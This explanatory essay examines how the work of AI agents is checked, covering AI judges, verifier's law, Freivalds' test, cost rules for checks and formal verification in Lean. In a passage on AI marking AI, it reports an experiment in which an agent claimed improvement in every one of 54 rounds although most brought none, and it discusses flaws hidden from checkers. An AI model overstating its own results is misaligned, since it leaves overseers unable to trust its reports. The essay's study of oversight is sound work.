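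Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's abilities one at a time and tested each version on the work of OpenHands. A judge that could only answer questions about requirements matched the consensus on 65% of them. Agreement rose to 76% when the judge had a map of the project's files, to 82% when it could also read them, and to 90% when it could also find the right file for each requirement. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake led to others. *WeaveBench* (2026), a later benchmark of agents that use computers, avoids this by starting its judge afresh for every case.

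The humans needed 86.5 hours. Zhuge and colleagues put the cost at $1,297.50 by assuming $15 an hour, which is a low wage for an expert. The judge that inspected files took about two hours and cost $30.58. The plain judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because it did not select which material to read.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a wider range of work in *AJ-Bench*. They collected 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, file and database management, and office software, and restored the files or database as each agent had left them. They then compared the same model as a judge with and without tools. They scored the judges by F1, which is high only if a judge accepts most of the correct work and little of the wrong work. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. GPT-5-mini's largest gain was on presentations,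 from 45 to 76. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75, slightly below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools and slightly above GPT-5-mini with tools.

You et al. found no such consistent gain on three benchmarks in which the judge chooses between two fixed answers. Several judges that used tools or multiple agents did worse on these benchmarks than ordinary reasoning models. A fixed pair of answers leaves the judge less to inspect, so these results are stronger evidence against using an elaborate judge everywhere than against inspection itself.

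For professional work, supporters often cite OpenAI's GDPval. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and published 220 of them. Experts from each occupation compared the work of an AI with the work of a human professional without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues also built a grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. Writing a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, they measured agreement between a human score *H* and the grader's score *A* as the average of

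1 − |H − A|

The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin. The grader could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because it had no internet access and three because it could run only Python.

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, adapted this measure for a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks. Their judge, GPT-6 Luna, gets the agent's files and final answer along with the request and a rubric averaging 71 criteria. It looks at rendered pages and runs code to inspect spreadsheet formulas. It does not get the files the agent worked from, because each criterion already states the expected value. Three experts graded one piece of work from each of 50 tasks. On the more important criteria,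 the judge agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed.

Judges' results rose from 66% to 96% in a year partly because the questions became easier. Experts in GDPval chose between two whole pieces of work, and style and structure affected their choice. Experts in *MKA* answered narrower questions, such as whether a value falls within a stated tolerance. The experts' own agreement rose from 71% to nearly 100%, which shows how much easier the questions had become.

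Small error rates also matter more when a rubric is long. Finley and colleagues pass an attempt only if it meets every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 2.1% of the criteria that a piece of work meets, and these errors are independent, flawless work would pass a 50-criterion rubric about 35% of the time (0.979⁵⁰). More flawless work would pass if the errors were clustered in a few pieces of work. Singh and colleagues instead report the weighted share of criteria met, partly because a single error by the judge can change an all-or-nothing result.

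Somebody also had to write those narrow questions. The experts behind *MKA* spent three to eight hours on each task, assembling the files, solving the task and writing the rubric. This is a problem for the coverage argument, because nobody will spend hours on a rubric for one memo either. Supporters can reply that a model can write the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human reviewers rated automatically generated rubrics for business cases acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. The automated scores agreed with human scores about as well as human graders agreed with each other, but they were 6.4 percentage points higher on average.

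### Whether judges improve with models

A fixed test suite will keep missing the list-price mistake, but a judge may start to catch it when the shop switches it to a better model, even if nobody has thought to test for discounts. Supporters expect this advantage to grow, since judges should improve along with the agents they assess.

*AJ-Bench*, which tested models from 2025, only partly supports this. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75, up from 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 54, down from 61 for GPT-5. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72 at low effort, 76 at medium and 74 at high. Adding tools raised scores by about 13 points, a larger difference than either change of model made.

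A shop can also update its tests. The day after a customer complains, it can add a test for a discounted order, and an AI can write it. Switching to a new judge means measuring its errors again, because they will differ from the old judge's. Changing judges also makes it harder to compare agents. *WeaveBench* uses GPT-5.5 to judge every agent on its leaderboard, which keeps the scores comparable but gives up the improvement from newer models.

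### An AI marking an AI's work

Many people first object that using AI to check AI is circular. If one AI can make a mistake, another may miss it, and an AI judging its own work may be even less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed to have improved its work in each of 54 rounds. When the agent's own verdict determined whether to keep a change, every change was kept, although measurements showed that 56% of the rounds had brought no improvement or had made things worse. On a task where the judge could verify success from the work itself, its verdicts matched the measurements.

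Supporters reply that a second reader helps to the extent that it makes different errors from the agent. It is more likely to do so if it has different information, a different task or a different underlying model.

Having a different task from the agent may by itself help a judge a good deal. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers conclude that independent judges reading this evidence could have caught many of the failures. But their annotator, Claude, read only trajectories from failed runs. A monitor in daily use would have to pick out the same clues among many successful runs, and the study does not show how many false alarms it would raise.

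Using a different model as the judge can also help. Patwardhan and colleagues' grader, which ran on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI judge partly to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI instead, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. This is weak evidence, since a biased judge could have raised GPT-6 Astra's score without lifting it out of last place.

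Adding more AI judges may bring less variety than expected. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, an AI judge with the reference solution agreed more closely with another AI judge (a correlation of 0.73) than with the human expert (about 0.50). The AI judges seemed to share a standard that differed from the expert's. If two models both read "price paid" as the price on the label, the shop won't catch the mistake by asking the second one.

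## The case for letting the cost of checking decide

The shop will run its refund tests after every change to its software, but nobody will need to check the fund memo more than once. People who hold a third view think that differences like this should decide which evidence to use, and that neither direct checks nor AI judgement is better in general. They compare the cost of checking a piece of work with the cost of producing it, and they want a direct check where checking costs much less, which means the *cost gap* is large. Where a direct check would cost as much as redoing the work, they would rather ask an AI judge or accept some errors.

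An unreliable agent can still be useful if its errors are easy to find. John D. Cook writes in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who can identify the other 10%. Without a way to do that, the user has to treat all of the work as suspect.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, considers it easy to check whether a formal proof is sound or whether code passes a particular test. He considers it hard to check whether a proof written for human readers is sound or whether code fulfils its specification. The difficulty therefore depends on the exact question as well as on the field. He also considers it easy to check whether a joke is funny, because people's reactions are themselves the right answer, so an easy check isn't always a direct one.

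### Easier or harder to check than to do

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), gives the best-known account of the gap in effort between doing a task and checking it. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a completed grid against the rules. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works.

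For other tasks, checking takes about as much work as doing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means more or less adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Checking can also take more work than doing. Confirming every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

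The Instagram example relies on a narrow idea of what "works" means. A visitor can see that photographs load, but can't see whether the site stores passwords safely. Similarly, a cashier can watch the refund software issue one refund in seconds, but would need much longer to confirm the amounts for every kind of discount. The gap can therefore be wide for one requirement of a task and narrow for another.

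Wei adds that people can widen the gap by preparing. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but a programmer with good test cases can check any number of solutions quickly. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would settle many answers, but someone would still have to look up an obscure name. Someone also has to prepare the answer key or the tests, and that work is easy to forget once the check takes seconds.

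Wei's main interest is in training. According to what Wei calls "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task suitable:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

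Wei supports the law with the record of AI benchmarks. Nearly all the popular ones of the past decade had the first four properties, and AI had solved most of those proposed so far. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the record shows that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check and offers little evidence about the others. Factoring a large number into primes illustrates why the fifth property matters. Multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right, but the result doesn't show how close a wrong answer was, so a model can learn little from its failures.

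The first four properties also matter to someone accepting finished work, who needs an agreed standard, a low cost per check and few wrong verdicts. The ability to rank solutions matters less, because the shop either installs the refund function or doesn't. If verifier's law is right, agents will tend to make the fewest errors where checking costs little, because developers trained them there, and the most where it costs a lot. This is awkward for the third view, because a wide cost gap shows where people can check work at low cost, which may not be where they most need to check it.

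### An exact example of the gap

We know how much computation it takes to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, and how much it takes to check the result. If A and B each have *n* rows and *n* columns, their product AB has n² entries. The schoolbook method computes each entry from a row of A and a column of B in *n* steps, where a step is one multiplication and one addition. The whole product therefore takes n³ steps.

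Suppose an agent reports that AB equals some matrix C. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that can check this without calculating AB. The checker tosses a coin for each entry of a list of *n* numbers, the vector *r*, writing 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The checker then multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times *r*:

A(Br) = Cr ?

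For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent reports 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the wrong answer passes. If *r* is (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the test rejects it. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

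A wrong product never does better than that. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one entry that isn't zero, say the one in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of Dr is then

dᵢⱼrⱼ + (terms that do not involve rⱼ)

Whatever the other coins show, at most one of the two values of rⱼ can make this sum zero. The test therefore accepts a wrong product at most half the time. After *k* rounds with fresh coins, the false acceptance rate is at most

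(1/2)ᵏ

Twenty rounds bring the false acceptance rate below one in a million. With exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes, so the false rejection rate is zero. Rerunning the shop's full-price test doesn't help, but repeating this check does, because each round uses a new random vector and the bound holds for every possible error.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each multiplication takes *n*² steps. The next table ignores constant factors such as this three. For *n* = 10,000, it compares the 100 million steps needed to check the product with the number needed to compute it.

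| Method of multiplying | Exponent | Steps to produce | Producing divided by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| Strassen's, 1969 | about 2.81 | about 170 billion | about 1,700 |
| Best known before October 2026 | about 2.371 | about 3 billion | about 30 |
| OpenAI's, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion | 10 |

The last row comes from AI. OpenAI proved in October that the exponent is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extended the argument to every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a 111-page preprint of 24 November, OpenAI then proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) discusses this preprint in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. According to *OpenAI заявила, что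 нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for matrices of this size. The Lean version of the proof covers methods that use no division.

If the exponent were 2, as a long-standing conjecture held, the gap between multiplying and checking could nearly disappear. With an exponent of 9/4, the gap grows with the size of the matrices, in proportion to n^(1/4). For matrices with 10,000 rows, though, better methods of multiplying have reduced the gap from ten-thousandfold to tenfold, while the check has stayed the same.

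Constant factors matter when the gap is that small. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test, with three multiplications each, take 60n², or 6 billion, steps. That is still about 170 times fewer than the schoolbook method takes, but six times the 1 billion in the table's last row. At present, nobody could multiply matrices of this size in a billion steps. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turns OpenAI's first proof into an explicit algorithm and calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. For someone using ordinary software, Freivalds' test still takes much less computation than redoing the multiplication.

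Something similar happens when an agent drafts in a minute what used to take a programmer a day. If a reviewer still needs an hour, checking has gone from a small part of the total cost to nearly all of it. But cheaper production can also make a check more valuable, because the agent can offer several candidates. Cunningham models this as a search. Suppose the values of *m* candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and finding out the true value of any one costs *c*. The best strategy is to check candidates until one is worth at least σ, and otherwise to keep the best of them. The expected gain is then

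V = σ − σᵐ⁺¹/(m + 1), where σ = 1 − √(2c)

When a check costs 0.125, going from one candidate to ten raises the expected gain from 0.375 to 0.5. When a check costs 0.005, it raises the gain from 0.495 to about 0.87, so the nine extra candidates add three times as much. The model assumes that the check always reveals the true value. If the check sometimes accepts bad work, each extra candidate is also another chance for a bad one to get through.

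### Whether checking is easier in general

Some people go further and say that checking is nearly always easier than doing, which would make most work safe to delegate. Part of this view's appeal comes from theoretical computer science. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes the P = NP problem as asking whether a problem that can be verified in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that some problems can be verified but not solved in polynomial time, which would make their solutions much easier to check than to find.

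In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this belief concerns only NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth considers it a much less impressive claim that checking is easier than solving within that class. Outside it, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

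Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that someone who delegates work doesn't have to rule on every borderline case. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, judging a pile of 6.000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Someone who wants a program that stops can also reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth answered that the difficulty arises when a check has to work on every possible input, especially if an adversary is looking for inputs that will fool it. Asking for another attempt is less reassuring when the next one may just hide its flaws better.

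Christiano has the stronger argument here if the agent makes only honest mistakes. The shop can refuse a refund function that its programmers can't follow and ask for a plainer one, although some of the code it rejects will be correct. But sending work back helps only if some correct answer is easy to check. No diet's long-term effects are obvious on the day a nutritionist receives it, so rejecting one diet after another wouldn't produce one that is easy to check.

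Another commenter suggested semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example than programs that stop. Making one takes a single multiplication once the primes are known, but confirming that a large number is a semiprime seems to require factoring it. The number is hard to check because the evidence is missing. Whoever made it knows the two primes and can supply them, and a computer can then quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. A further commenter concluded more generally that the producer should supply a proof with the answer, and that the checker can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. A Lean proof works this way, as does a research brief that gives the page for every quotation.

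Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about flaws that nobody has found yet. Christiano accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but argued that a problem is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. A second AI could therefore look for problems and leave people to confirm them. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike made the same argument about code that is too long for people to review reliably.

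Wentworth doubted that confirming a reported flaw is always easy. People would mostly fail to notice any flaws too subtle to recognise even when shown, so the apparent rarity of such flaws proves little. Wentworth also pointed to juries, which hear each lawyer attack the other's reasoning and still have a reputation for unreliable verdicts. Christiano replied that software offers a way to settle the matter, because someone who claims that a program is vulnerable can attack it and show the result. Christiano also found, from entries in a contest for innocent-looking but malicious C code, that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

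The strongest point on either side is that a flaw can sometimes be demonstrated, which turns an opinion into a direct check. If a monitor reports that the refund function uses the list price, the shop can run a discounted order and see €90 come back. The jury comparison is much weaker because, as another commenter noted, jurors who misunderstand or ignore the legal standard may still have followed the argument. Some flaws can't be demonstrated, though. If a reviewer says that the fund memo overlooks the client's main concern, running a program won't settle the question.

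After Christiano had left the discussion, another commenter asked how any of this could show that work has no flaws. Each problem an AI reports may be easy to confirm, but once people have fixed them all and the AI finds no more, the user still has to decide whether to believe that none remain. Suppose 20 of 100 results are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. After people fix everything it reports, four wrong results remain, and the same reviewer may well miss them again. Showing that no errors of a given kind remain requires a proof or an exhaustive test that covers every case. Without one, the user should trust a clean review only as far as the reviewer's known record of catching errors justifies.

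Whether four wrong results in 100 are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. The shop can live with a few wrong refunds, but four faulty controllers among 100 aircraft would be far too many. Christiano and Wentworth disagreed over a similar question after Christiano offered peer review as an everyday example of checking that is easier than doing. Wentworth replied that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if referees faced a death sentence for missing a problem. Christiano answered that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud is enough for delegating to AI.

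In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that the deeper disagreement was over whether checking is "easy" in some general sense, which would make delegation viable almost everywhere. Wentworth illustrated this with household goods, and readers replied that the claim was only that checking is easier than doing the work. A refrigerator may have faults that its owner never noticed, but they are a reason not to buy one only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than spotting them. This is a fair defence of delegation, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to accept a particular result, because a check can take less effort than the work and still take more effort than it is worth.

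### When a check pays

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how much loss it prevents. Without any check, the expected loss on each result is the chance that the result is wrong times the cost of the error. A check prevents the part of that loss that comes from the errors it catches. It therefore pays if

F/N + v < q · d · L

Here *F* is the cost of building the check, *N* is the number of times someone will use it, and *v* is the cost of each use. *q* is the chance that a result is wrong, *d* is the share of errors that the check catches, and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, minus the cost of fixing an error that the check catches. In the earlier notation, *q* is 1 − *p* and *d* is 1 − *f*.

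Suppose a test suite costs $5,000 to build and $0.10 to run on each result. The agent gets 20% of results wrong, the suite catches 80% of those errors, and each missed error costs $100. The suite then prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8 × $100 = $16 per result. Over 1,000 uses, it costs $5.10 per result, for a net saving of $10.90 each time. If it is used only once, it costs $5,000.10 to prevent an expected loss of $16. The suite saves more than it costs if it is used at least 315 times.

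A false rejection costs money too, because someone redoes or investigates work that was correct. If the check rejects a share *r* of correct results and each such rejection costs *R*, the rule becomes

F/N + v + (1 − q) · r · R < q · d · L

If the suite wrongly rejects 10% of correct results and each false rejection costs $20, its saving over 1,000 uses falls from $10.90 to $9.30 per result. The suite would lose money if each false rejection cost more than about $136, for instance because it held up a large order.

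The same rule applies to an AI judge. Say that writing its instructions costs $5, that each verdict costs $1 and that it catches 60% of errors. Leaving false rejections aside, the savings per result compare as follows:

| Number of uses | Test suite | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$4,984.10 | $6.00 |
| 1,000 | $10.90 | $11.00 |
| 10,000 | $15.40 | $11.00 |

These figures are invented, but they show how the better choice can change while the work, the agent and both checks stay the same. The judge is the better choice for a single memo, and the tests are better for software that the shop will check thousands of times. At about 1,000 uses, the two are almost equally good.

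A large enough potential loss can justify building a check for a single use. With the other figures unchanged, the $5,000 suite would pay for itself on its first use if an error cost more than about $31,000. Overstating a holding by $25.7 million in a client's first report might do that much damage, and a separate recalculation would then be worth building for that one memo. Cook similarly contrasts a recommendation engine, whose occasional bad suggestion loses a few sales, with an aircraft collision avoidance system, where an error could be catastrophic.

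The rule does not include the cost of producing the work. That cost matters indirectly, because when production is cheap, people request more results and can replace a rejected one at less expense. But a check is not justified just because it costs much less than the work. Even a test that is a thousand times cheaper is a waste if the errors it catches would do no harm. If an error could kill someone, a check can be worthwhile even when it costs twice as much as the work. The third view is therefore more convincing when its supporters compare the cost of checking with the loss it prevents, rather than with the cost of production.

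AI also changes the figures. If an agent can write an equally good test suite for $500 instead of $5,000, the suite pays for itself after 32 uses. But an agent that misread the refund rule may build the same misreading into its tests. If *d* then fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the suite would take 64 uses to pay for itself.

*d* is the easiest quantity in the rule to overestimate, because it covers every error that matters to the user, including those outside the specification. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into collision avoidance software and found that the formally verified software rested on unrealistic assumptions. The proof guaranteed that the software worked if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, but aircraft that always flew that way would have little need for it. The proof caught every error only within those assumptions.

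## How the cost of checking varies by domain

To apply that rule to a kind of work, people need to know the cost of producing a result, the cost of checking it, and what the check leaves unsettled. In 2026, AI sharply reduced the one-off cost of building a check (*F*) for formal proofs. It has helped less with checking work that somebody has to read, and some claims still take years to test.

### Formal mathematics

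Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians began to check it. Two months later, one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, partly with help from his former student Richard Taylor, and published the 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that translating such a proof into Lean is slow because Lean needs every step that a human reader would skip. Mathematicians expected the translation to take years.

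Dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard had £1 million and five years for a similar project. De Moura told Superinteressante that Buzzard laughed in April when asked whether AI would help. Buzzard checked the agents' proof by compiling it and running a tool that compares the theorem with an independent copy of the statement. He reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof "checks out".

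The 11 days and the five years are not for quite the same job. Buzzard had promised to reduce the theorem only to results known in the 1980s. He had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and write a guide to the modern proof for human readers, and he is still working on both. Claude proved the whole theorem, following a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The agents also had help from a platform called Prove2Me, which records which theorems depend on which others. In earlier attempts without it, they had lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

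Anthropic has not published the cost. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that models write. That output would cost $60,000 for every $10 charged per million tokens, and the text the agents read would add to the bill. Buzzard wonders whether the total came to more than £1 million. Smaller jobs cost far less. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

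Once a Lean proof exists, checking it takes only computer time. On a machine with 96 processor cores, checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Claude wrote the Riemann hypothesis proof in Lean from the start, so it needed no translation.

The Fermat check was hard to justify as a way to catch errors, because Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound. That put *q*, the chance of an error, at about one in a thousand. Newer papers sometimes rely on results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has fully written down, and Buzzard expects machines to expose incomplete arguments in such papers. An 11-day check is much more useful for a paper that few people have read closely than for one that number theorists have studied for 30 years.

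Building a check also takes less work as more mathematics is formalised. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the startup Axiom used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields, from about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean. Later proofs can reuse this background, whereas previously anyone who wanted to check a new result in algebraic geometry would have had to formalise much of it first.

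### Software

Before AI could write proofs, very little software was worth the effort of proving correct. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that proving the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the small core of an operating system, required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about half a working day per line of code.

This is in line with De Moura's estimate that proof used to cost ten times as much as building the software. If a programmer writes 20 lines a day, proving one day's code at seL4's rate would take one person ten days. De Moura gave the estimate in an interview without tying it to a particular project, so the seL4 figures are better evidence.

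When AI made code cheap, the ratio of proof effort to coding effort at first became worse. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic built in two weeks for under $20,000. Nobody had formally verified it, and at seL4's rate, a proof by hand would take about 230 person-years.

AI has since reduced the effort needed to write the proofs too. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The conversion took about a week, according to a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, and Claude needed little human guidance.

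Two projects on the encryption behind the messaging app Signal give a better idea of current costs. Inc. Russia reports that a tool built by the researcher Chuyue Sun and colleagues completed one verification job on the Signal protocol in half a day for under $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months. The $500 appears to cover only running the tool, not developing it.

In a larger job, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code spent four weeks proving security properties of Signal's core cryptographic code, such as that messages sent before and after a temporary break-in to a device stay protected. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that such work has historically taken expert teams years. The proofs concern the compiled program that runs on the device, which made the job much longer but means nobody has to trust a tool that translates source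 code into Lean. Of the 6.5 million lines of Lean, 5.3 million connect the program's individual machine instructions to the mathematical description, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

People still did much of the checking. Experts reviewed every specification, and the agents marked 1% of the codebase for a second look, which is about 65,000 lines if the figure refers to the Lean code. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the system proved the faulty version insecure both times. The specifications were therefore strict enough to catch at least those two bugs.

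UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the project's cost. The proof covers parts of the protocol, not the whole app. The Signal Foundation's earlier verification work made the job faster. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, says in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

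A proof may also need more work after it is finished, which the decision rule leaves out because it counts *F* only once. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Quentin Ochem, who works for the verification-tool vendor AdaCore, had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed and was still correct, but the newest version of the proving tool could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take several days of concentrated work, put it off for years, and finally gave it to an AI agent. De Moura warns of the same problem with provers that search for a proof by rules of thumb, because an update can change the search. A Lean project avoids some of this by recording the exact version of Lean it uses, but a change to the program itself can still invalidate the proof.

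For code that people check by reading, the most useful figure would be the ratio of review time to writing time. The research group METR asked the maintainers of three open-source projects to record both times for AI-written changes, but didn't report an average for either.

### Why a program is harder to prove than a theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians have agreed on what it means for centuries. Mathlib already contained the statement when Claude began. For most programs, nobody has written a comparable statement. Metz, of The New York Times, points out that somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

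Even the zlib requirement, that compressing data and then decompressing it should return the original, is less simple than it looks. The theorem Claude proved covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), a limit Claude chose because it made the proof easier to finish. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. Two functions that returned every input unchanged would satisfy it, so it doesn't prove that the library compresses anything. Morrison's project also ran zlib's existing tests on the Lean version, which covers some of what the theorem leaves out.

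The shop's refund rule would need several such decisions. Besides settling the questions about gift cards and the start of the 30 days, whoever writes the specification has to decide whether two refunds of €60 on one order count as a refund above €100. A programmer who makes these choices alone may prove that the code follows a rule the shop doesn't want. Unlike a theorem, the rule may also change, and then somebody has to revise the specification and prove the code again.

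De Moura agrees that writing specifications will become the main work of software engineering. To make that work easier, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. AI can then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same answer. The shop's accountants could use their refund spreadsheet as the specification, and the comparison would cover every order instead of a sample.

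AI can also draft the specification, which further reduces the work but makes the result less certain. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Will Wilson of the testing company Antithesis reports that the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests still found defects afterwards. AI has therefore reduced the work of writing proofs much more than the work of agreeing on what to prove, which now makes up a larger share of the total.

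### Tasks with a final state to inspect

When an agent cancels a booking on a website or reorganises files on a computer, a program can read the resulting database or folder almost instantly. Deciding what the program should find there takes more work. In the case of the airline customer who asked an agent to cancel duplicate bookings, somebody has to find the duplicates before writing down the correct final state, and finding them is most of the task.

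Preparation time matters much less for a benchmark than for live work. Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to prepare the starting database and the expected result for one task. If researchers test 50 agents on it four times each, that is nine seconds of preparation per run. A real customer makes the request once, so the check would take the full 30 minutes of preparation for a job that a clerk could have done in ten minutes.

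Companies can check an agent's live work with little effort by using rules that apply to every run. For example, a shop can write a single assertion that no refund exceeds the price paid, then run it on thousands of orders. But the assertion can't detect a refund of the right size on the wrong order. To find that error, the checker has to compare the refund with the customer's request.

An AI can write a separate check for each request, but in the Android phone experiment described earlier, such scripts marked more failed runs as successful than a judge that explored the application first. The final state also doesn't show whether the agent followed the company's policy.

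### Data analysis and scientific code

Rerunning an analysis takes almost no human effort if its author saved the data, code and software versions. The computer time needed depends on the analysis. A spreadsheet recalculates in a second, while a climate simulation may need as much time as its first run did.

The errors that take the most work to find are usually in choices that a rerun repeats. Suppose the shop asks an agent whether customers who receive a refund buy again. The agent drops everyone who ordered without an account, since their later orders are hard to trace. If those customers rarely return, the reported rate of repeat purchases is too high. To find the problem, a reviewer has to read the code and know something about the shop's customers. As Wei's example suggested, that can take as long as writing the analysis.

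A programmer can test part of the code by feeding it invented data with a known answer. For example, if 40% of the invented customers buy again, the code should report 40%. The test is quick to build and can be rerun after every change. But if the invented customers all have accounts, the test won't show how the code handles customers without accounts.

A second analyst could instead start from the raw data without seeing the first analysis. This used to double the cost, so few people did it for routine questions. A second AI agent makes it affordable. A disagreement between the two results would be a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both agents may drop the same customers for the same reason.

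### Research papers and cited reports

A text search can confirm the quotations in a research report within seconds, but a reader needs a few minutes per citation to decide whether the cited page supports the claim. At four minutes each, 60 citations take four hours to check, although an agent may have written the report in far less time. The reader would still not know which important sources the agent had missed, and may have to repeat the search to find them.

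Research papers have the same problem on a larger scale. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, says people can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem, and the hard part is now verifying and evaluating them.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, still relies on human reviewers. It received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 conference write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. They expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member, compared with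 about eight if there had been 800 papers.

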